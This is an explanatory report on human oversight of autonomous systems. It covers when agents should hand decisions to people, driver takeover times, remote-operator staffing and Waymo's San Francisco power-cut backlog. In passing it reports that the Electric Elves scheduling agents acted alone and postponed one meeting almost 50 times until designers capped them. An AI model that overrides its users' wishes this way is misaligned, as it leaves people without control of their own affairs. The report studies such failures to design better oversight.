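The enormous losses come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so the ranking of the strategies is more informative than the size of the losses. Asking the user is very valuable for a small meeting, but adds nothing when the user is hard to reach and barely matters to the meeting.

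The working system chose its strategies by looking ahead at the user's possible replies and movements. It monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months, and the agents never repeated the four failures. The remaining mistakes were typically minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. These results are encouraging, but the users included the system's designers, and nobody ran the old and new versions side by side.

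Some users also adjusted to the agents and started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later account of what went wrong, lists social norms and privacy among the project's lessons.

### Finding the best time limit

A port tractor that has stopped and requested a driver is following the strategy "ask, then act alone", where acting alone means entering fallback and parking in a bay. Scerri and colleagues give a general equation for the strategy's expected value and suggest differentiating it to find the best time to stop waiting. The derivation below does not come from their paper.

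Let the operator answer at a constant rate r, so that the average response takes 1/r seconds. Let H be the value of the operator's decision, A the value of acting alone, and W(t) the total cost of waiting for t seconds. If the tractor waits at most T seconds, the expected value is

V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ r e^(−rt) [H − W(t)] dt + e^(−rT) [A − W(T)]

The integral covers the cases in which the operator answers in time. The last term covers those in which nobody answers, which has probability e^(−rT). Differentiating with respect to T gives

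V′(T) = e^(−rT) [r(H − A) − W′(T)]

Since e^(−rT) is never zero, the slope is zero only when

W′(T) = r(H − A)

Waiting one more second adds W′(T) to the loss from delay, but it also brings a chance r of an answer worth H − A more than acting alone. The tractor should stop waiting when W′(T) reaches the expected benefit, r(H − A).

For the tractor, suppose the average response takes 30 seconds. An operator who drives the tractor round an obstacle saves the port €40 compared with leaving it in a bay. In tens of euros, H − A is 4 and the waiting cost is 0.001t². The marginal cost of waiting at time T is 0.002T, and setting this equal to 4/30 gives a T of about 67 seconds. By then, operators will have answered 89% of calls.

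The table shows how the limit changes. All the figures are illustrative.

| Situation | Best time limit |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 67 s |
| Operators take 60 s on average | 33 s |
| The operator's help is worth twice as much | 133 s |
| Waiting costs four times as much, as it might under a busy crane | 17 s |

Slow operators get less time because each extra second of waiting is less likely to bring an answer from them but does just as much harm.

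The time limit also affects whether the tractor should call. A call costs €20. With a 67-second limit, it saves about €24 on average compared with going straight to fallback, and with the 30-second placeholder it saves about €20.50, barely more than it costs. If operators take a minute on average to respond, a call saves only €9 even with the best limit, so the tractor should park without asking for a driver and leave the supervisor to arrange its recovery.

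The formula applies only if each extra second of waiting does more harm than the last. If every second does the same harm, the tractor should wait indefinitely when that harm is below r(H − A) and not ask at all when it is above. Scerri and colleagues likewise found that an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the user if replies arrive at a constant rate and the harm from waiting doesn't accelerate.

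The assumption of a constant response rate is often wrong. An operator who has been silent for a minute may have left the desk, in which case an answer in the next second is less likely and the tractor should give up sooner. The same condition works if r is the chance per second of an answer at time T, given that none has come yet. The port can estimate r from its call logs, separately for quiet and busy periods, since operators answer more slowly when several tractors are queueing.

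### Several machines and one person

Scerri and colleagues considered one decision at a time, and warned that a person who is sent many decisions is less likely to answer any of them promptly. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this problem for software agents that share one human. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can search for or request from the human. The paper assigns separate penalties to notifying the person, to getting the answer, and to each period in which a task is unfinished.

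In this model, an agent may need to ask before it gets stuck. If it has other work to do, it can send the question early and keep working until the answer arrives. It can also keep searching for the answer itself. If it finds the answer first, it can withdraw the question, and the person will have been interrupted only by the notification.

Each failed search makes the next one less promising. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the information, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success, but the chance drops to 17% after one failure and 10% after two. A tractor looking for lane markings under spilled grain is in a similar position, and should call a human after a few failed scans. If it finds the markings while it waits, it might cancel the request, but the port would have to add that transition to its protocol.

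Wang and colleagues proved that no method that scores each agent separately can always put the questions in the best order, because the best order depends on everything else that is waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18–31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. These results assume that the person's answers are always correct and that the agents know their chances of finding information, and the port can't count on either.

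### Allowing for operators who don't intervene

In the cases so far, the machine has started every exchange. An operator may also need to take over from a machine that hasn't asked for help, and may fail to do so. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes this possibility in a model called Flip-Team.

The model gives the human more power to switch control than the machine has. The machine can take over from the human only if both agree. When the machine is in control, an agreed handover to the human always succeeds. If the human tries to take over without a request from the machine, the attempt succeeds with a probability called the override propensity. This single number represents everything that might affect whether people intervene, including trust, workload and how critical the task is.

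A switch costs h for the human's part and a for the machine's. If the human overrides without a request, the team pays only h, but an agreed handover costs h + a. Suppose human control would save an amount D over the rest of the task, and call the override propensity v. In the simplest version of the model:

- An override saves vD on average, so it beats leaving the machine in control if D is more than h/v.
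- An agreed handover saves the whole of D but costs an extra a, so it beats an override if D is more than a/(1 − v).

An override is therefore the best choice only when D lies between h/v and a/(1 − v). That range exists only if v is at least h/(h + a), which is 0.6 when h = 0.3 and a = 0.2. With these values, an operator with a propensity of 0.7 should override if human control would save between 0.43 and 0.67. At a propensity of 0.3 the range doesn't exist, so the team should either leave the machine in control or arrange an agreed handover.

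So if the port's operators rarely step in unprompted, the tractors must call them more often. Banik and Hovakimyan also suggest alerting an operator who is too unlikely to step in, or making it easier to take over.

They propose estimating the propensity by counting how often people override when they have the chance. But an operator who leaves a properly working machine alone lowers this estimate as much as one who isn't watching. The port would get a better estimate by counting only occasions when reviewers later decide that intervention was needed.

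#### The quadrotor simulation

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated four-rotor drone that had three seconds to descend to a target height. The simulated human corrected errors faster than the autopilot, but its control carried a higher penalty. The override propensity was 0.3 at the start of the descent, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 near the end. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

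| Method | Total cost | Average switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Autopilot always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Switch to the human when the error passes a fixed limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Switching at a fixed error limit did worse than never switching, because the limit did not account for the drawbacks of switching or the chance that the human would respond. A port that calls an operator whenever a tractor drifts off its line could have the same problem.

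Flip-Team's advantage was modest. Its cost was 6% lower than with the human always in control and 11% lower than with the autopilot always in control. The paper's conclusion reports reductions of 35% and 47%, which contradict the paper's own table.

No human subjects took part. The simulated human had the same goal as the autopilot, so the simulation could not produce the conflicts over control that occurred between the operator and the software in Chiou and colleagues' trial with a physical robot. In earlier experiments by the same group, operators switched levels of autonomy partly because they preferred one level, perhaps because they didn't trust the software or liked being in control. The simulation used a propensity that its designers chose, so it can't show whether the threshold would work with people like that.

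### Why designers still add fixed rules

Wrong inputs can produce a bad waiting limit. Suppose the port thinks operators take 30 seconds on average to respond, but they take 60. It sets the limit at 67 seconds, and each call saves about €5 on average instead of the expected €24. Since a call still costs €20, the port loses about €15 per call, and it could not detect the error from the formula alone.

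The machine's estimate of its own reliability may be even worse. Pathak and Krishna tested six vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, and found that the models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether their diagnoses were correct. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type that the researchers checked, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning cut how often the models chose it from 78–100% to 0–6%. The models also asked about as often when a question cost four times as much. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should depend on measured accuracy and stated costs. The port could measure accuracy by checking a sample of the tractors' decisions.

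Some errors in the inputs are harmless. Scerri and colleagues varied the costs in their system and found that small changes hardly affected its behaviour around the values they used, but could alter it sharply around other values. A port should run the same test on its own figures before relying on them.

Users of Electric Elves wanted guarantees as well. Some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. A user could forbid Friday to act alone in the five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the others whether the user was coming. The software chose the most valuable strategy only from those that obeyed such rules. It also ruled out any earlier action that might lead to a forbidden situation. If a port forbids tractors to wait on the ambulance road, for example, a tractor shouldn't enter that road when it might have to stop there for an answer.

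The designers also prohibited an agent from postponing the same meeting more than three times, whatever the calculation recommended. The earlier case of almost 50 delays could not happen again.

Even with fixed rules, the software still had to calculate how long to wait. Ten rules collected from all the users removed 1,180 of the 2,760 situations it had to consider, but left it many strategies to choose from. Where conditions hardly varied, a fixed rule could be enough. For choosing speakers, the team replaced its planning software with three lines of code that waited for the group's leader and then decided alone. In a test on past records, the two versions closed the bidding at similar times.

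*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) argues that similar strategies could govern today's AI agents, provided that the models account for people's availability and that users can limit what an agent may do.

The port can therefore calculate how long a stopped tractor waits, but it should keep the mandatory triggers and collision braking outside the calculation. It should also set a ceiling, say 90 seconds, on any wait for a driver. That ceiling would shorten the 133-second wait in the table above, and would limit the damage if a fault in the call log made the operators look much faster than they are.

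## Checking that a person can take over in time

The port's time limit for accepting a call applies to a tractor that has already stopped, so a slow answer only delays the work. If the tractor is still moving, a slow answer can lead to a collision, so the port has to compare the time available with the time people need to take over. Most of the evidence on how long that takes comes from experiments with self-driving cars.

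### Why touching the wheel isn't enough

Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway while the driver reads a message on her phone. A lorry has stopped in the lane ahead, and the car sounds an alarm. The driver now has to:

1. notice the alarm and look up;
2. understand that the lorry isn't moving, and find out whether the next lane is free;
3. decide whether to brake or change lanes;
4. act, which includes putting down the phone and getting her hands and feet to the controls;
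5. stabilise the car, so that it holds its lane at a suitable speed.

*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) covers the first four steps under the names perception, cognition, decision-making and response. In practice the steps overlap, and a startled driver may grab the wheel before she has seen the lorry. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) note that the time drivers need to get physically ready varies little between situations, possibly because the movement is partly a reflex. Hands on the wheel are therefore weak evidence that the driver understands what is happening.

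Researchers usually time a takeover until the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, studied what happens after that point. They combined two simulator experiments in which 58 drivers made 704 takeovers on city roads. The drivers played a puzzle game on a phone until the car warned them that automated driving would end in five seconds.

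The drivers were looking at the road again about 2 seconds after they took over, but their steering took about 8 seconds to settle and their speed took 8 to 10 seconds. Some of that steering was probably necessary, since one of the takeovers involved changing lanes. However, the last measurement began only 12 seconds after the takeover, so the researchers could have missed slower changes. In other experiments that Gruden and colleagues describe, drivers had to say "stable" when they felt fully in control, which took them between 11.5 and 28.7 seconds on average.

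### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest collection of results, covering 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It includes 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

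To find out what makes people faster or slower, the team compared conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something that isn't handheld, compared with no other task | +0.29 s |
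| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Alarm with sound, compared with a visual alarm only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each rest on five or fewer studies, so they are less certain than the others.

Drivers who have more time to take over respond later because they use the time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Zhang and colleagues caution against treating a short takeover time as a goal. Some of the studies found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too sharply.

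Age had no consistent effect, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Liang and colleagues also found conflicting results. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or becoming less absorbed in other tasks. Specific abilities may predict who will cope better than age does. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), working memory best predicted whether a driver avoided a collision, followed by hand–eye coordination and driving experience.

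People take over faster with practice, which suggests that many published times are too short. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove under several conditions, so many of their takeovers were not their first. An ordinary driver might face a first emergency after months of uneventful trips. The port's operators will have the same problem, because most of their practice is with tarpaulins.

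### Why the average is the wrong figure to design for

If a car allows just enough time for the average driver, many drivers will be too late. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take control when nothing was wrong. Drivers responded more slowly and less consistently when they had been reading a newspaper than when they had been monitoring the car. Takeovers lasted from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). UN Regulation 157 allows a car to begin stopping itself 10 seconds after it alerts the driver to take over, and the slowest driver would not yet have taken over by then.

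Drivers could take even longer than 25.7 seconds to take over. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports that the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so the drivers knew another was due. Someone who has been reading undisturbed for an hour could well be slower.

Average takeover times also leave out the worst cases, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time to include. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from rare, extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis can't establish how much warning is safe.

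In the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed, recommendations for how much warning drivers need ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, they left 6 seconds after a takeover that took 2.65 seconds, less time than the steering in Gruden's experiments needed to settle. More warning isn't always better, because a driver who sees no reason for an early request may treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues expect results to improve as the warning gets longer and then to worsen, but nobody has yet measured which length works best.

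Some cars give far less warning than the experiments do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports road tests in which two cars drifting out of their lanes requested a takeover only about half a second before they left them. Almost no driver who relied on the request could have responded in time.

#### What simulators can and can't show

Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. A simulator lets researchers repeat the same emergency safely, but participants know they can't get hurt, so they may feel less need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues think the direction of an effect, such as the delay from holding a phone, is more likely to hold on real roads than the exact number of seconds.

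Takeover times in real cars can be quite different from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with an average time of about 1.1 seconds. The people in those cars may have been employed to watch the road, so this average doesn't show that ordinary drivers are quicker than the simulators suggest.

### Taking over from a distance

A remote operator has to complete the same five steps with less information. The video on her screen is slightly old, and her command takes time to reach the tractor. If these delays total 0.3 seconds, a tractor moving at 5 m/s travels 1.5 metres during that time.

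Delay also makes steering harder. If the operator doesn't see the effect of a correction immediately, she may add another and make the tractor weave. In the 1960s, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan studied people using a remote-controlled arm with a delay, and found that they learned to move it a little, wait for the result, and move it again. This works for an arm that stays where it is, but a tractor keeps rolling while the operator waits. The port's 2 m/s limit on remote driving reduces the problem, since at that speed the tractor covers only 0.6 metres in 0.3 seconds.

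A single camera also makes depth hard to judge. The operator can't compare the views from her two eyes, or move her head to see which objects shift most. She doesn't feel the tractor brake, tilt or slide on a wet quay either. The port can partly compensate by drawing distance lines on the video and showing the tractor's speed and slope.

The driving studies offer a little indirect evidence on whether remote operators respond more slowly because they can't feel the vehicle move. A desktop simulator, like a remote console, has a flat screen and doesn't move. Zhang and colleagues found average takeover times of 2.67 seconds in such simple simulators and 2.57 seconds in moving simulators and real cars, and the type of simulator had no significant effect. So a lack of motion may not delay the first response much. But these simulators had negligible network delay, and takeover time doesn't measure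 how well people drove afterwards.

The slowest step for a remote operator may be building a picture of the scene. A driver has travelled along the road in the car, but an operator may open the video of a tractor she hasn't looked at all morning. She has to work out where it is, which way it faces and what is behind it. Even drivers in the car need time to understand the situation. Gruden and colleagues cite research in which drivers understood it best with 16 to 30 seconds of warning. The port's operators may need a different amount of time, so the port should measure how long they take at their own consoles.

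### Novice and experienced supervisors

In one recent experiment, more experienced people intervened later. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. They watched a map and camera video, and could help once in each tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to head for.

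The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened. In each tunnel the robot eventually failed, for example by getting stuck in a narrow passage. The researchers compared each intervention with a reference moment, when the robot had been at the failure point for 10 seconds. They then simulated what the robot would have done after receiving the waypoint.

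| Group | People | When they intervened | Ground the robot covered afterwards | Average confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 11 | Earliest | Not significantly different from the robot alone | 7.0 |
| Intermediate | 11 | Later, nearer the failure | More than the robot alone | 4.2 |
| Experienced | 5 | Later, nearer the failure | More than the robot alone, and the most in three of the four tunnels | 6.8 |

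Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. Experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover by itself, and when they stepped in, they pointed it away from the obstacle. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates directed the robot into the narrow passage causing the trouble. In another, the robot did better alone than with help, because its only serious mistake came near the end and few participants noticed it.

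Novices were as confident as experienced operators, although the novices' help made no clear difference. This suggests that operators may not be reliable judges of their own readiness, but only 19 of the participants rated their confidence. Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help, and this preference was strongest among novices.

The experiment has several weaknesses. It included only five experienced operators, and the researchers sorted people into groups afterward, based on their own accounts of their background. The published statistics also appear to treat the 108 runs as independent, even though each person contributed four, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

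Jiang and colleagues studied a robot that was stuck, so waiting did little harm. Waiting would be dangerous if a tractor were heading towards a person. The port should therefore train its operators to give a stopped tractor time to find its own way, but to press "stop" immediately if they see a possible collision. It shouldn't assume that operators who are good at waiting will also be quick to press "stop".

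### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In all these experiments, the participants knew that something was about to happen. An operator on an ordinary shift might watch for weeks without seeing an emergency.

During a long watch, people get worse at noticing rare events. This vigilance decline affects even people who are trying hard, as in the experiments Bainbridge cited. Liang and colleagues add that prolonged monitoring can cause fatigue without making a person sleepy, so an operator who looks awake may still be slow to understand an alarm.

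Over-trust develops when an operator has seen the tractors brake correctly thousands of times and expects them to do so again. The operator then either stops checking or sees a danger and waits for the tractor to deal with it. If the tractors handle 9,999 hazards out of 10,000, this expectation is nearly always right, which is why telling people to be careful has so little effect. The rare failure can be fatal. In 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking away from the road.

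#### What attention monitoring can fix

A camera can detect that an operator has left her seat, closed her eyes or picked up a phone. This is useful because a handheld device adds more than a second to the average takeover. *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* (2026) also covers methods that use signals from the body and the vehicle's movement. Liang and colleagues consider gaze and physical readiness the best tested of these signals. Heart rate and similar measures are less dependable. Gruden and colleagues lost many heart-rate readings because drivers moved their arms as they took over.

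Detection helps only if it leads to a response. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that detects an operator's fatigue and adjusts operations. At the port, a remotely driven tractor could slow down when its operator looks away and stop if she doesn't look back.

Monitoring is much less effective against over-trust. In test-track experiments published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable automated car for half an hour. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag in the lane. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking straight at it. An attention monitor would have rated these drivers as ready, but many had evidently expected the car to avoid the object.

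Little comparable evidence exists on how quickly people can take over from software agents. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run computer networks. It treats research on human supervision of automation as evidence borrowed from other fields, and finds that the evidence for safeguards gets thinner as agents move from diagnosing faults to changing systems.

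### The time budget for one tractor

Suppose a person steps into the path of a tractor travelling at 5 m/s, and the tractor calls a remote operator instead of braking. The example time budget below assumes that the operator is free and already at her console.

| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The tractor detects the person and calls | 0.5 s | 2.5 m |
| Link delay, for the video and the command together | 0.3 s | 1.5 m |
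| The operator notices, understands, decides and presses "stop" | 5 s | 25 m |
| The brakes respond | 0.3 s | 1.5 m |
| The tractor brakes to a halt | 2 s | 5 m |
| Total | 8.1 s | 35.5 m |

With an operator, the tractor travels 30.5 metres before it begins to brake. If its own automatic braking takes effect 0.5 seconds after the person appears, it stops within 7.5 metres, travelling 2.5 metres before braking and 5 metres while braking. Allowing another 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond, as in the table, raises this to 9 metres, about a quarter of the total stopping distance with an operator.

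A faster network would hardly help, because removing the link delay entirely would save only 1.5 metres, while the tractor travels 25 metres in the 5 seconds the operator takes to respond. Five seconds is also optimistic for someone who has to open the video first. If she needs 20 seconds, the tractor travels 110.5 metres in all.

Slowing the tractor down helps much more. An operator who takes 5 seconds to respond could stop it within 12 metres if it were travelling at no more than about 1.8 m/s. Remote driving is easier to justify because the operator is already watching. If she reacts to a hazard in 1.5 seconds while driving at 2 m/s, the tractor travels 2 × (0.3 + 1.5 + 0.3) = 4.2 metres before braking and 0.8 metres while braking, or 5 metres in total.

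The port can now sort hazards by whether a slow operator, rather than an average one, would have enough time. In the table, a slow response is 20 seconds, and the other delays bring the total to 21.1 seconds.

| Hazard | Time before braking must start | Can the port count on a remote operator? |
|---|---|---|
| A person 12 m ahead of a tractor at 5 m/s | 1.4 s | No. The tractor must brake by itself. |
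| A closed gate 100 m ahead, at 5 m/s | 19 s | No. A quick operator would manage, but a slow one wouldn't. |
| The same gate, after the tractor slows to 1 m/s | More than 90 s | Yes, if the tractor stops by itself when nobody answers. |
| A tarpaulin in front of a stopped tractor | None needed | Yes, for identifying the tarpaulin and choosing a way round. |

A remote operator can't protect a tractor against brake failure, because her stop command uses the same brakes. The tractor needs a second way to stop, such as spring-loaded brakes that engage when the power is cut.

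A ground worker with a stop button can see the danger directly. But even if the tractor begins braking 1.5 seconds after a person appears, it travels 7.5 metres before the brakes engage and another 5 metres before it stops. The total of 12.5 metres is too far if the person is 12 metres away. The button is still worth having because the worker may see someone the sensors have missed, and even late braking reduces the speed of impact.

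## Staffing the control room

The port can meet every time limit in its rules only if an operator is free to answer. That depends on how often the tractors call, how long each call takes and how many calls arrive together.

### How many machines one person can serve

In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working at once. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it going again.

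fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Each tractor in the invented port needs 3 minutes of help once every two hours, so its neglect time is 117 minutes. The fan-out is (117 + 3) ÷ 3 = 40, which suggests one operator could serve the whole fleet.

That works only if each tractor calls just as the operator finishes with the last one. If two call together, one has to wait, and an operator with no idle time never catches up. Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell later added waiting to the formula, including the time a machine stands idle because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. The original fan-out is best treated as an upper limit. Even then, the 3 minutes must include the time an operator takes to work out where the tractor is and what surrounds it.

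### Waiting for a free operator

Agner Erlang, who worked for the Copenhagen telephone company, published a formula in 1917 for callers waiting for a free line. It suits control rooms too. If λ is the number of requests per hour and s the average handling time in hours, the workload is a = λs. For the port, a = 20 × 0.05 = 1, or one operator's full working time. With c operators, the chance that a request has to wait is

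P = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B), where B = (a^c/c!) × c/(c − a)

The mean delay over all requests, including those answered at once, is P × s/(c − a). With two operators, B = ½ × 2 = 1, so P = 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1) = 33%, and the mean delay is ⅓ × 180 = 60 seconds. The chance of waiting longer than t is P × e^(−(c − a)t/s). The last column below gives this chance for t = 2 minutes, the port's limit for identifying an obstacle.

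| Operators | Requests that wait | Mean delay over all requests | Requests that wait more than 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 60 s | 17% |
| 3 | 9% | 8 s | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2% | 1 s | 0.3% |

With two operators, the supervisor would receive three or four overdue calls an hour. With three, she would get about one every two hours.

Erlang's formula, known as Erlang C, assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate. It also assumes that handling times vary randomly around their average, with many short calls and a few long ones. Any operator can take any call, operators take calls in order of arrival, and no caller gives up. The workload must also be smaller than the number of operators, or the queue keeps growing, which is why the table omits the case of one operator.

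The formula counts only people at their desks, so staffing must also allow for breaks. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Senator Markey that the trucking company's remote staff work 12-hour shifts and must leave their workstations during breaks. In its own reply, May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, reported 80 minutes of breaks in a working day of 8 hours and 15 minutes. With that break schedule, the port would need four people on the rota to keep three at their desks.

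Extra calls can increase delays disproportionately. The hazard detector discussed earlier produced 12 false alarms an hour. If each takes 3 minutes to handle, they raise the mean delay with two operators from 60 seconds to more than 5 minutes. With four operators, doubling the calls from 20 to 40 an hour adds only about 15 seconds. The mean delay then rises to about 90 seconds at 60 calls an hour and more than 4 minutes at 70. At 80 or more, the queue has no stable length. A manager who watches only the average delay may see little warning before the control room is overwhelmed.

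### When every tractor asks at once

When visibility drops below 50 metres, the port's trigger table requires every tractor in the fog to call an operator, so the calls arrive together. Engineers call this a common-cause event, because one cause produces many failures or requests that a calculation had treated as independent.

If all 40 tractors request help at once, four operators need 40 × 3 ÷ 4 = 30 minutes to clear the queue. The average tractor waits 13.5 minutes and the last four wait 27. Under Erlang's assumptions this would practically never happen, so the 1-second average wait doesn't reflect it. Answering every call within two minutes would take 40 operators, since no one could finish a 3-minute call in time to take another.

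### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, creating a backlog that delayed replies and added to the congestion.

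Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars had no notable trouble during the first hours. At about 5 pm, the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

The company had at first refused to disclose the number of stops. Its filing counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautioned that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), both described the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but it counts stops, and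 some cars stopped more than once.

City records show some of the consequences. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a unit on its way to a fire, and a third was in the way at the burning substation. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, but the city documented at least four.

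Emergency dispatchers who tried to get cars moved also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The port could easily repeat this mistake if the same operators handled both requests from the tractors and calls from the fire brigade.

Nobody outside Waymo can say how much of the disruption its cars caused. SFMTA acknowledged that it is hard to separate the cars' effect from the power cut's, and that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded. Waymo has not published how long each stop lasted or how many agents were on duty that evening. But Waymo itself said that requests came in faster than its agents could answer them, and it had little reason to invent that explanation.

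Waymo could have suspended the service sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, its incident-response manager said it had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The company had also relied on the electricity supplier's overly optimistic estimates of when power would return. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Some of those reports may have come in late, but suspending a service doesn't by itself free a car that is waiting for an answer.

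#### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the regulator that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. SFCTA recorded that by the March hearing Waymo had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a form of triage. The company also claimed to have improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED reported that its representative could not give numbers.

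Marking a region is the most promising of these changes, because one human decision can replace hundreds of similar ones. At the port, a supervisor could declare fog once and send every tractor to a bay at 1 m/s, instead of having operators handle 40 separate calls. But a mistaken declaration would also affect every vehicle at once.

Better information about traffic lights also helps only with causes that somebody has anticipated. In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026). Such information would not have helped there. San Francisco asked the state for broader measures, including emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet and joint exercises to test them. California's Assembly Bill 1777 requires companies to staff a hotline on which first responders can reach a human operator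 within 30 seconds.

### What Waymo's staffing figures leave out

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) disclosed that, as of 17 February, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The fleet was providing over 400,000 rides a week.

Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which allows at most about 1.8 minutes of help per ride, even if they are never idle. The true figure must be lower, since some of the 70 are on a team that handles collisions and talks to the police. So the cars clearly do most of their driving without help.

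But the ratio can't show whether 70 people are enough. Erlang's formula requires the rate of requests and the time each one takes, and Waymo has disclosed neither. It also hasn't published how many cars are on the road at busy hours or how long the slowest replies take. If Waymo had 70 agents on duty during the power cut, and all of them had been handling only San Francisco, there would still have been about 12 cars in the affected area for each agent.

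The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argued that the public can't judge how autonomous the cars are without the intervention frequencies, which the companies withheld. May Mobility replied that its rate changes quickly and that comparisons between companies could mislead without a standard definition. This is a fair objection to ranking the companies, but a regulator could address it by defining a request and requiring every company to count the same way. Motional said in its letter to the senator that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. That share can fall while the total number of interactions rises, so it doesn't show how busy the staff are.

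Later disclosures have not filled the gap. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas and still keeping its exact fleet sizes private, so the February ratio may be out of date. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026) relayed an analysis of Tesla's reports to the federal road-safety regulator and noted that Tesla still doesn't reveal how often its remote operators intervene. Without that figure, it is unclear whether five low-speed crashes amount to an alarming rate. Senator Edward J. Markey announced in March that he was working on a bill with reporting requirements for remote operators (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

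### What the port can do about a surge

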